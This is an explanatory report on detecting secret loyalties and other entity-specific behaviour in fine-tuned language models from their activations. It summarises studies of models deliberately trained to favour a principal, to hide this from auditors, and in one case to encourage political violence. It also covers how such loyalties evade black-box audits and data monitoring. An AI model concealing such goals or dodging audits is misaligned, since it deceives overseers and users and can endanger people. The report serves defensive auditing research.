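# Detecting entity-specific learned behaviour in fine-tuned language models from representation geometry

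## What is entity-specific learned behaviour, and why look for it inside the model?

Entity-specific learned behaviour is a change, acquired in training, in how a language model treats one person, organisation, country or product, while its treatment of comparable ones stays much the same. The change can favour or disfavour the entity. For example, a model may recommend one company's products more often, soften its criticism of one government, or give one politician's supporters help that it refuses to other politicians' supporters. This report covers changes acquired during fine-tuning, when developers take a model that has already learned language from a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a style, a skill or a set of rules.

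Fine-tuning also changes behaviour that isn't tied to any particular entity. Suppose a retailer of office equipment fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a year of its customer-service chats. The model learns to give shorter answers, apologise and ask for an order number, whatever the customer asks about. This is fine-tuning drift, the change that fine-tuning causes regardless of which entity, if any, it targets. Suppose also that the retailer's staff often recommended one supplier of printer ink. The model now recommends that supplier too, even when a customer asks an open question and several other suppliers would serve them equally well. Only this last change is entity-specific. It can arise without anyone intending it, and a user would find it hard to notice in a single conversation, because recommending a decent ink supplier looks like ordinary help.

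Both changes came from the same training run and are in the same weights. The fine-tuned model differs from the original almost everywhere, including on sentences about the supplier, its rivals and the weather. To find the favoured supplier, a researcher has to isolate the small part of the difference that concerns it.

### Layers, adapters and controls

A language model of the current kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and it passes this vector through a stack of a few dozen layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it:

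h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ and u(ℓ) is what the layer contributes. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token the model's representation or activation there. After the last layer the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Roughly speaking, the vector reflects the word itself near the bottom of the stack and the word about to come near the top. The layers in between tend to carry more of what the passage is about, which makes them the natural place to look for a change in how the model handles an entity.

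Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that determine each update. Retraining all of them takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers freeze the model and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank changes to the weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter adds 128,000, less than one per cent. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare their activations at each layer and token.

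The original model is the easiest one to compare with, but it is often a poor choice because its differences from the fine-tuned model include all of the drift. A better choice is a control model, which lacks the behaviour in question but is otherwise as similar as possible to the suspect model. For the retailer, this would be a model fine-tuned on the same chats with the ink recommendations removed. People who download a model from the internet rarely have a control model, and they don't know for certain which models carry a hidden preference. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, to test detection methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours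 when asked.

An audit is an examination of a model for unwanted behaviour. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send prompts and judge the text the model returns. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read the weights and activations, and alter them while the model runs.

### Secret loyalties

Much of the recent work concerns one kind of entity-specific behaviour, secret loyalty. In their position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should take up the problem. They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds the condition that somebody caused the loyalty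 intentionally.

That condition matters for a real case that Kwon and colleagues point to. Grok 4, a deployed frontier model, systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI built the model and described the behaviour as unintended. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the stricter sense, though it came close to one in the looser sense. Activations cannot show whether the behaviour was intended, because intention is a fact about the people who trained the model. Measurements inside the model can establish at most that it handles one entity differently and acts on the difference.

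Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty operates. This runs from a trigger that an attacker fixes in advance, such as a password, to cases where the model continuously assesses for itself whether the context offers an opportunity. Action space breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from a single pre-specified action, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, to whatever the model judges useful to the principal. A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions is close to an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed input produces a fixed output.

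Where a loyalty falls on these dimensions probably affects how much of it can be found inside the model. A model that gives one fixed output in response to a password need not use its representation of the principal at all, and Kwon and colleagues expect that narrow loyalties based on such direct statistical associations may be harder to detect. A model that looks for chances to advance its principal's interests has to keep track of who the principal is and what would serve it, even in conversations where it ends up doing nothing. By this reasoning, broad loyalties, which are more dangerous, should also be easier to detect from inside the model. This has not yet been shown, since most existing model organisms have narrow loyalties.

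Loyalty to a particular entity also helps the defender by narrowing the search. A backdoor's trigger can be any string of characters, whereas the governments, companies and individuals with the motive and means to corrupt a model form a long but finite list that an auditor can check by name. Kwon and colleagues call this a defensive foothold. They contrast it with emergent misalignment, in which some narrow training causes a broad turn towards harmful behaviour that serves no one in particular.

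Kwon and colleagues propose that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, should test whether a model gives one entity special action-guiding status relative to controls. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the status is action-guiding. Every language model represents France differently from Belgium because it was trained on different text about each, and fine-tuning a model on documents about a company will change how it represents that company, even if the documents are only a product catalogue. A loyalty also requires that the entity's interests change what the model does. Kwon and colleagues caution that it may be hard to tell representations directed by loyalty from ordinary knowledge of the entity.

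### What black-box audits caught

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in the May preprint *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much an auditor can learn about a model by watching what it does. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight chat model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The principal is a politician, whom the preprint calls A. When a user shows extreme views that would benefit A if the user acted on them, the model encourages the user to act, up to and including political violence. Otherwise it behaves as a standard assistant. Unlike a password, the activating condition can be met by countless different conversations, but the kind of action is largely fixed, which is why Lamerton and Roger call the loyalty narrow.

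Before auditing the models, they checked that the loyalty was present, using conversations written by a language model that had not been used for the training data. The activation rate is the share of conversations with the right condition and the right principal in which the model shows the loyal behaviour in at least one turn. It was 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% from the smallest model to the largest, over 200 conversations each. Principal selectivity is one minus the share of conversations in which the model shows the same behaviour towards someone else when the user's views are equally extreme. It was 99%, 100% and 100% over 100 conversations about eight other politicians. Selectivity for the condition, measured on conversations about A in which the user was not an extremist, was between 97.5% and 98.5%. A fourth model, a 7B variant trained for comparison, was less selective and also favoured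 politicians who resemble A.

These figures rely on verdicts from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lamerton and Roger compared 50 of its verdicts with their own labels. 45 matched, and the other five were all false positives for loyalty. The activation rates are therefore slightly too high, and the selectivity is, if anything, too low.

The loyalty barely changes the model's output in ordinary conversation. Lamerton and Roger took responses from a public collection of chat logs and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities, P, and the fine-tuned model's, Q. This is the average of log(P/Q), weighted by P, and it is zero when the two agree exactly. For the 7B model it was 0.0043, so the fine-tuned model gave the original's likely next tokens about 0.4% less probability in the geometric average. The training deliberately kept the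 divergence low, so the result shows what a careful attacker can achieve, not what fine-tuning does by default. An auditor who looked for a large overall shift in the model's everyday output would have passed these models.

Lamerton and Roger ran the audits at five levels, which differ in how much the auditor knows. At each level they used five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty; writing the first words of its answer; writing the first words of a supposedly private scratchpad; dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a sentence about a secret loyalty; and letting it write both sides of a conversation, so that it questions itself. Each technique produced 30 completions per model and level. The last three columns of the table give the detection rate over all 150 completions.

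| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A hidden objective | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | Condition, principal and behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activating condition | Principal and behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | Condition and behaviour | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
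| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Confirmation | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The best single result at level 4 was 17%, from questioning the 7B model directly. At level 5, which Lamerton and Roger treat as a ceiling and hardly count as auditing, questioning the 32B model directly reached 33%. The untrained versions of the three models scored zero at every level.

The zeros need careful reading because an answer counted as a detection only if it matched the planted loyalty. The judge's instructions required the principal, the condition and the behaviour together, so an answer that named A but got the rest wrong would not have counted. The judge was strict for good reason, since models asked leading questions readily invent secret loyalties that nobody trained into them. Lamerton and Roger checked the judge's positive verdicts by hand and report that a third were false. Still, a real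 auditor might have followed up a partial confession that the experiment discarded.

They also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent that plays a user in long conversations with the model under test, 20 times per model and level. Up to level 4, its scores mostly did not distinguish the loyal models from the untrained ones. At the ceiling, they labelled the conversations by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of those with the three loyal models, but they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5B model. A small model with weak safeguards helps extremists of all kinds, including A's supporters, so without this comparison the loyal 1.5B model's 40% would have been mistaken for proof of trained loyalty.

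A comparison between principals did work. In a further audit of the 7B model at the ceiling, Lamerton and Roger replaced A's name with those of four other politicians and repeated the five techniques. The detection rate was 18% for A and between 4% and 8% for the others. With Petri, A stood out on three of four scores. When Petri was given only the principal's name and not the condition, the same comparison showed no meaningful separation.

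### From the outside to the inside

In theory, an auditor could search by comparing principals. They would list the plausible principals and conditions, test every pair, and see which one stands out. Lamerton and Roger judge that this would take too much compute for even a moderately broad list. Fifty principals and twenty conditions make a thousand pairs, so at 20 Petri conversations per pair, the auditor would have to run and evaluate 20,000 conversations for one model. The search would still miss any condition that nobody had thought of.

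Inspecting the training data worked better. In a further experiment, Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary chats and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. Even when only one conversation in 32 was a loyalty example, one of the three highest-rated conversations was a real example, and a reader who saw it would have started an investigation. The models trained on these mixtures remained loyal, with activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5%, and the five techniques at level 4 caught them even less often than they caught the main models. But inspection requires unaltered training data, and somebody who downloads a finished model has no training data at all. *AI Integrity* (2026), which profiles possible attackers, says insiders have direct access to training infrastructure and data, so they could presumably also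 alter what an auditor receives. Lamerton and Roger add that recent work on subliminal training, in which harmless-looking examples pass on a trait, may make it possible to evade such monitoring entirely.

The remaining option is to examine the model itself. The conference abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes dataset monitoring and white-box auditing as "likely necessary complements" to black-box techniques. A black-box audit can catch a loyalty only when the model acts on it or discloses it, and an auditor who does not know the trigger condition will spend nearly all of the time on prompts that do not meet it (off-trigger prompts). Activations are available on every prompt, so if training has changed how the model represents A, the change might show even on a harmless question about A's career that the loyal model and its control answer identically. Lamerton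 and Roger also cite earlier work in which simple linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, detected models with planted backdoors.

These results don't show that white-box methods succeed, because Lamerton and Roger tested none. The black-box methods may also have failed partly because the organisms show their loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the held-out ones. A more general loyalty might be easier to detect with black-box methods. Results on other organisms are also more favourable to black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their most effective auditing tools used auxiliary models to generate diverse prompts for the model being audited. They also found that audit success depended heavily on how the organism was trained, with models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. The zeros in the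 table therefore cover only one training recipe, one family of models and one kind of loyalty, but they are still a reason to test white-box methods.

### What a positive finding must show

Any two models with different weights have different activations, so a difference alone is not informative. To count as real, it must recur with other prompts and another training run, and it must be larger than the difference between two models without entity-specific behaviour, compared in the same way. These conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Compared with the original model, the retailer's model would meet them through its new manners alone, even if it favoured no supplier.

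The difference must also be specific to the entity. If the representation of the ink supplier has moved, the researcher needs to know how far the representations of rival suppliers have moved in the same model, just as Lamerton and Roger needed the four other politicians for comparison. Comparable entities that the fine-tuning is not thought to have targeted are called placebo entities because they provide a baseline, as a placebo does in a drug trial. But even a shift that the rivals do not share may reflect only new knowledge of the supplier, or a liking for it that never affects a decision. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software project by 2vane, compares a loyal model with a content-matched control in the residual stream, and is designed to distinguish an entity that is a reason for the model to act from one that the model merely likes.

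The last requirement is a connection to behaviour, which even a good detector may lack. In the forum post *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They took the vector's direction from a probe built with the same questions that researchers at Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the user of a suspect model would not know the trigger. A direction can therefore help to detect a backdoored model even if the backdoor works through another part of the computation. For the retailer's model, the corresponding test would be to remove the suspected difference while the model answers an open question about printer ink, and see whether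 it still names the same supplier.

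## How can the representations of two models be compared?

To compare the retailer's model with its control, a researcher runs both models on the same set of prompts and records each model's activation at a chosen layer and token position. This gives two sets of vectors, paired by prompt. There are several ways to compare them, and each misses some kinds of change.

### Prompts, layers and token positions

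Both models must receive exactly the same tokens, including the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. If each model wrote its own answer and the researcher recorded activations over those answers, part of the difference in activations would come from the different wording. Recording activations on the prompt alone, or giving both models the same pre-written answer, is safer.

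The prompts need not mention the entity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and still found traces of the fine-tuning topic. For a change concerning one entity, it is more direct to use varied sentences that name it, plus the same sentences with the names of comparable entities swapped in.

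Minder and colleagues worked at the middle layer, but the results depend on which layer is used. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared the representations at layers 7, 13 and 22 (of 26) in Google's small chat model Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning. The difference grew with depth and became harder to summarise. After training on a language-inference task, a single direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance in the differences at layer 7 but only 32.6% at layer 22. It makes sense to try several layers, but if a researcher tries twenty and reports the one with the largest difference, that difference will be partly due to chance. Researchers should choose the layer using one set of prompts and measure the difference on another.

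The token position determines how much of the text an activation can reflect, since it draws only on the current token and earlier ones. Researchers usually choose one of three positions:

- At the last token of the entity's name, the model has read the whole name but not the question that follows. This suits a search for a change in how the model represents the entity itself.
- At the last token of the prompt, the model has read everything and is about to answer. A preference that affects the answer has a good chance of showing here, but so do the retailer's apologies and requests for order numbers.
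- An average over all tokens is less sensitive to the wording, but it dilutes a local change. If only 2 of 40 tokens have shifted, the average shifts by a twentieth as much.

Minder and colleagues averaged over prompts separately at each of the first five positions. When they extended the comparison to 128 positions, the most informative position depended on the model and the training, and later positions were generally less informative. Their text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what happens when the entity's name appears.

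### Subtracting one model from the other

Write aᵢ for the suspect model's activation on prompt i, and bᵢ for the control's. The activation difference is δᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, and its mean over n prompts is

δ̄ = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

Its norm, ‖δ̄‖, is the length of this vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The mean keeps only what the prompts have in common. Suppose the retailer's model represents the ink supplier more warmly when a customer asks for a recommendation and more evasively when a customer asks about leaking cartridges. If the two shifts point in opposite directions, they cancel and the mean is close to zero. The norm also has no natural unit. Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so a norm of 6 may be large at one layer and negligible at another, and researchers often divide the norm by the typical length of an activation.

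Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors can differ substantially even when their cosine is close to 1. If they have equal length, their difference is √(2 − 2cos) times as long as either one, so at a cosine of 0.96 the difference is 28% as long as each activation. Activations on different prompts also tend to share a large common component, which raises the cosine even when the part that varies with the content has changed a lot.

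Both measures assume that a given coordinate plays the same role in the two models. This is usually a fair assumption for two fine-tunes of one base model, because both started from the same weights and, according to earlier findings cited by Minder and colleagues, fine-tuning leaves a model remarkably close to its starting point in weight space. The assumption is less safe after heavy training. When Minder and colleagues replaced part of a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B's activation with the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting text, even when the replaced part lay along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. They attributed this to a substantial divergence between the two versions.

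Directions in unrelated models can't be assumed to match, because each model started from its own random weights and nothing in training determines which direction will carry which information. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which the same rotation is applied to every activation in a set, leaving each one perpendicular to its original direction. The cosine between the original and rotated activations is then zero for every input, but no information is lost, since a later layer could reverse the rotation. If the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, subtraction isn't defined.

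### Comparing patterns instead of coordinates

The usual solution is to compare how each model arranges the prompts relative to one another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, is the best-known measure of this kind. Put the suspect model's activations in a matrix A with one row per prompt and the control's in a matrix B, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

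CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through the table AAᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of prompts in the suspect model, and the corresponding table BBᵀ for the control. CKA is the cosine between these two tables when each is written out as one long vector.

CKA ignores rotation and uniform rescaling of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that also ignores every other invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any representation with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Such a measure would be useless with thousands of dimensions and a hundred prompts, which rules out canonical correlation analysis, an older method of this kind, for most of the work discussed here.

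If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to the activation on every prompt, centring removes that vector and CKA stays at exactly 1. This is useful when the vector reflects the model's new customer-service manner. But if all the prompts are about the ink supplier, the vector may be the change the researcher is looking for.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation (reflections are also allowed) that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains:

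min ‖B − AR‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖∗, where RᵀR = I

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. With A and B centred and scaled to norm 1, the result lies between 0 and 2. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared Procrustes with CKA on BERT. They deleted the principal components of its last layer (the directions in which activations vary), starting with the smallest, until each measure put the damaged representation further from the original than that of a second BERT trained from another random start. With CKA, this took deleting 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. With Procrustes, it took deleting about 85%, and the probe's accuracy was still 70%. So CKA depends mainly on a few directions of large variance, and changes in other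 directions barely affect it. Procrustes is more sensitive to those changes, but still far from sensitive. For two fine-tunes of one base model, it also allows an unnecessary rotation, which can absorb part of a real change when there are few prompts.

Relative representations describe each item by its similarity to a fixed list of reference items, called anchors. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the method for connecting parts of separately trained networks, and other researchers have used it to measure bias between groups. In the notation of *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the description of an item with activation x is

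r = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)]

where a₁ to a_K are the same model's activations on the K anchors. For the ink supplier, the anchors could be sentences about reliable firms, late deliveries, stationery and lawsuits. Each model gives the supplier a list of K numbers, and the two lists can be compared entry by entry even if the models are unrelated. The list also has some meaning to a human reader, who can see that the supplier has moved towards the reliable firms. The method ignores rotation and rescaling. It misses movement in directions that no anchor covers, and if fine-tuning moves an anchor, every item seems to have moved relative to it. The 2022 paper left the choice of anchors as a subject for further research.

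A probe turns the comparison into a prediction task. The researcher trains a linear classifier, which gives each activation h the score s(h) = w·h, to tell the suspect model's activations from the control's. They then compute

AUROC = P( s(a) > s(b) )

for a random suspect activation a and a random control activation b. A probe can find a direction that none of the other measures would pick out, but its AUROC reflects how consistent a shift is and ignores how large it is. Suppose activations vary along the probe's direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and fine-tuning has moved them by 0.05. If they are normally distributed, the AUROC is above 0.999, although the shift may be a tiny fraction of an activation's length. A linear classifier in 3,584 dimensions can also separate 200 activations perfectly however they are labelled, barring coincidences, so only the AUROC on prompts that the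 probe was not trained on has any meaning.

### How a global score can miss one entity

CKA and Procrustes each give one number for a whole set of prompts. Kolling and colleagues looked at what such a number can conceal. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random start, a situation in which CKA is typically above 0.9. Then they scored each test image separately, using the cosine between its row in one model's table of dot products and the same row in the other's:

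PNKA(i) = cos( (AAᵀ)ᵢ , (BBᵀ)ᵢ )

Most images scored high, but on average 710 out of 10,000 scored below 0.85, and the two models disagreed most often on these. A researcher who saw only the CKA would have concluded that the models were much the same.

A rough calculation shows how this applies to a single entity. Take 1,000 prompts, of which a fraction p = 0.02 mention the ink supplier. Assume that the activations vary in about D = 50 effective dimensions, and that the 20 supplier prompts have the same average as the others before training. Fine-tuning now moves these 20 by r times the typical distance of a prompt from the centre, in a new direction, and leaves the other 980 where they were. Then

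CKA = 1 / √(1 + D p²(1−p)² r⁴)

With r = 1, a very large shift, CKA is 0.99, which most researchers would read as no change. The mean difference over all 1,000 prompts is only 2% as long as the true shift. The mean difference over the 20 supplier prompts recovers the full shift.

The r⁴ in the formula also means that a large enough shift has the opposite effect. CKA drops to 0.63 at r = 3 and to 0.07 at r = 10, although 98% of the prompts haven't moved. Davari, Horoi and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) and showed that moving a single point far enough is sufficient. Such a shift needn't affect the model's output, because the next layer may not use that direction. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports an experiment in which CKA fell to nearly zero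 as 2% of the points were perturbed by increasing amounts. CKNNA, a variant described in *RL's Razor* (2025) that counts only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models, did no better.

Small differences spread over many prompts barely lower the score either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes an approximation for a version of CKA computed from distances between items. After setting aside any stretching that affects all distances equally, the remaining irregular differences between two models lower the score by about σ²/(2ς²), where σ is the size of these differences and ς is the overall spread of distances. Differences a tenth as large as the spread therefore lower the score by only 0.005. CKA can be high even when one entity has changed a lot, and a few outliers can be enough to make it low. To find an entity-specific change, researchers have to compute the measure separately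 for each entity.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Comparing two models one entity at a time means using fewer prompts for each comparison, which makes noise a serious problem. The noise comes from the choice of prompts, since a model produces essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. The difference between the two models' activations varies from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to the entity, so a different set of sentences would have given a different mean difference.

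Take activations with 3,584 dimensions, the size in Qwen-2.5 7B, the model that Lamerton and Roger used for several of their experiments. Suppose that fine-tuning has not shifted the mean at all, and that each coordinate of the paired difference δᵢ varies independently between prompts with a variance of 1. Over 100 prompts, each coordinate of the mean difference has a variance of 1/100. The expected squared norm is the sum over all coordinates:

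E‖δ̄‖² = 3,584 × 1/100 = 35.84

The mean difference is therefore about 6 units long even when nothing has changed. Repeating the measurement with new prompts can make this error look like a real difference, because its squared norm has a standard deviation of only 0.85 and will fall between 34 and 38 in nearly every repetition.

The bias comes from multiplying the noise by itself. Write the measured mean as the true shift μ plus an error e. Its squared norm is

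‖μ + e‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·e + ‖e‖²

The middle term averages out to zero, but the last one is never negative. To get rid of it, divide the prompts into two halves of 50, compute a mean difference for each half, and take the inner product of the two:

(μ + e₁)·(μ + e₂) = ‖μ‖² + μ·e₁ + μ·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ come from different prompts and are independent, so the last three terms have an expected value of zero, leaving the true squared shift. If nothing has changed, the result is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the true shift has a length of 3, the result is about 9, give or take 1.3, which is easy to distinguish from no change. A single result can be negative if the true value is near zero and the estimate falls below it.

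Neuroscientists, who compare noisy patterns of brain activity, have used this approach for years. *Representational models* explains the upward bias of ordinary distances in the same way, by the squaring and summing of noise, and *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that when the true distance is zero, the cross-validated estimate is distributed symmetrically around zero. It is better still to use every pair of different prompts instead of one split:

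T = (1 / n(n−1)) Σ δᵢ·δⱼ, over all i ≠ j

This is the paired form of a statistic from Chen and Qin's *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010), which leaves out the product of each observation with itself. The textbook *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes Chen and Qin's statistic as an unbiased estimator of the squared distance between two means. In the example, the paired form reduces the standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.85.

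The correction matters most when the researcher compares entities. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that when some conditions are noisier than others, the bias differs between them and creates a pattern that isn't in the data. Unequal numbers of prompts have the same effect. With 20 prompts about the ink supplier and 200 about its rivals, the expected squared norm is 179 for the supplier and 18 for the rivals, even if nothing has changed. The supplier seems to have moved more than three times as far only because the researcher wrote fewer prompts about it.

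When the prompts are split, the two halves must be independent. If both contain rewordings of the same ten sentences, their errors will be correlated and some of the bias will return. The noise in real activations is also correlated between coordinates, which makes individual estimates scatter more widely but leaves the expected bias unchanged for a given total variance. Splitting removes only the noise from the choice of prompts. It doesn't remove fine-tuning drift or a quirk of one training run, because these are present in both halves.

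CKA has a related bias. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more dimensions than samples. The approximation they quote gives 0.97 for two random matrices with 100 rows and 3,584 columns. Real activations vary in far fewer effective dimensions than they have coordinates, so the inflation should be smaller, but it's hard to know by how much. Murphy and colleagues recommend using a debiased version, which stays near zero for unrelated data, together with a control that shuffles the rows of one matrix. A score that hardly drops after shuffling wasn't measuring agreement about the prompts.

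### Sparse autoencoders

All of these measures treat an activation as a point in space and don't try to interpret it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h from z:

z = f(W h + c), ĥ = D z + c′

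The function f sets an entry to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many nonzero entries. The columns of D are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a polite refusal.

Chopra used autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma 3 1B and released. The largest has 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers. He fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on one task. On held-out text, he measured the average cosine between the activations before and after fine-tuning. He then passed both sets of activations through the unchanged autoencoder and computed the cosine between the two lists of features. Each cell gives the cosine for the raw activations, followed by the cosine for the features.

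| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The raw cosine never fell below 0.960, while the feature cosine fell as low as 0.557. (The preprint's introduction gives 0.509 for what appears to be the same measurement.) Chopra concludes that the raw activations appear stable even though what they represent has changed substantially.

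This may be right, since a high raw cosine is weak evidence of stability. Suppose an activation consists of a common component 10 units long, shared by every text, and a component 3 units long that depends on the content. If fine-tuning rotates the content component until its cosine with the original is 0.557, the cosine of the whole activation is still 0.963. These autoencoders subtract a constant vector before encoding, which may remove much of the common component, so the change they show could already have been present in the raw activations.

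The gap could also come from the autoencoder. A feature with a threshold of 1.00 and an input of 1.02 is active, but lowering its input by 0.03 switches it off. If many features sit close to their thresholds, a small movement in any direction will change the list substantially. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from the original model and may describe the fine-tuned model's activations less well. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add a random vector to each original activation, as long as the shift from fine-tuning, and measure how far the feature cosine falls, but Chopra reports no such baseline. If the cosine fell to about 0.56 at layer 22, we could learn little about fine-tuning from the gap.

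Chopra's results are mixed on whether feature similarity depends on the direction of a shift or only on its size. At layer 22, the tool-calling model has a slightly lower raw cosine than the refusal model (0.976 against 0.980) but a much higher feature cosine (0.873 against 0.707). If the features merely amplified any movement, the model with the lower raw cosine should also have the lower feature cosine, so the direction of the shift seems to matter. The comparison is loose, however, because each model was tested on text from its own task, and the tool-calling test had only 13 examples. On the other hand, when Chopra nudged the original activations along the main directions of change, many of the features that switched on or off had nothing to do with the task. For the language-inference model at layer 22, 40% of them were features for computer code. He takes this as a sign that fine-tuning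 disturbs unrelated features, but the result would be roughly the same if small shifts switched whichever features were nearest to their thresholds. The preprint has a single author and covers one small model, and none of the four tasks involved a particular entity.

Features are useful to an auditor because they have labels, unlike a shift in the mean difference. For example, an auditor could investigate a feature labelled as praise for reliable suppliers if it was newly active whenever the retailer's model processed one company's name. The same threshold effects would apply to the rival suppliers' names, so comparing entities would cancel some of these effects. A dictionary trained only on the original model may have no entry for something that fine-tuning has introduced. This is one reason some researchers use crosscoders, a related tool that learns one dictionary from both models together.

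## How is a change aimed at one entity separated from general drift?

Measuring each entity separately keeps a change to one from being lost in an average, but the result still includes drift. Training on a year of customer-service chats slightly changes how the retailer's model processes every company's name. To find out how much of the ink supplier's shift is specific to it, a researcher has to estimate how far its representation would have moved without the recommendations. The control model helps because it learned from the same chats without the recommendations, and the rival suppliers help because they went through the same training run but weren't recommended. Difference-in-differences combines the two by taking the gap between the suspect and control models on the target entity and subtracting the same gap on placebo entities, here the rival suppliers. Economists use the same method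 to judge a new law, comparing the change in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't.

### Two models and two kinds of entity

Write h_S(e) for the suspect's average activation over a set of prompts that name entity e, at a fixed layer and token position, and h_C(e) for the control's. The difference-in-differences for the target e is

D = [h_S(e) − h_C(e)] − mean over placebos p of [h_S(p) − h_C(p)]

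D is a vector with the same dimension as an activation. To see what D removes, suppose each activation is the sum of the base model's activation h₀, a drift g that is the same for every entity within one model, and, in the suspect model only, a shift τ specific to the target.

h_S(e) = h₀(e) + g_S + τ
h_C(e) = h₀(e) + g_C
h_S(p) = h₀(p) + g_S
h_C(p) = h₀(p) + g_C

The first bracket equals g_S − g_C + τ and the second equals g_S − g_C, so D = τ. The base model's activations cancel, so the researcher doesn't need the base model, and its existing difference in how it represented the supplier and its rivals doesn't affect D. The drift also cancels, even if the suspect drifted further than the control. D would still include g_S − g_C without the placebos, and the original difference between the supplier and its rivals without the control.

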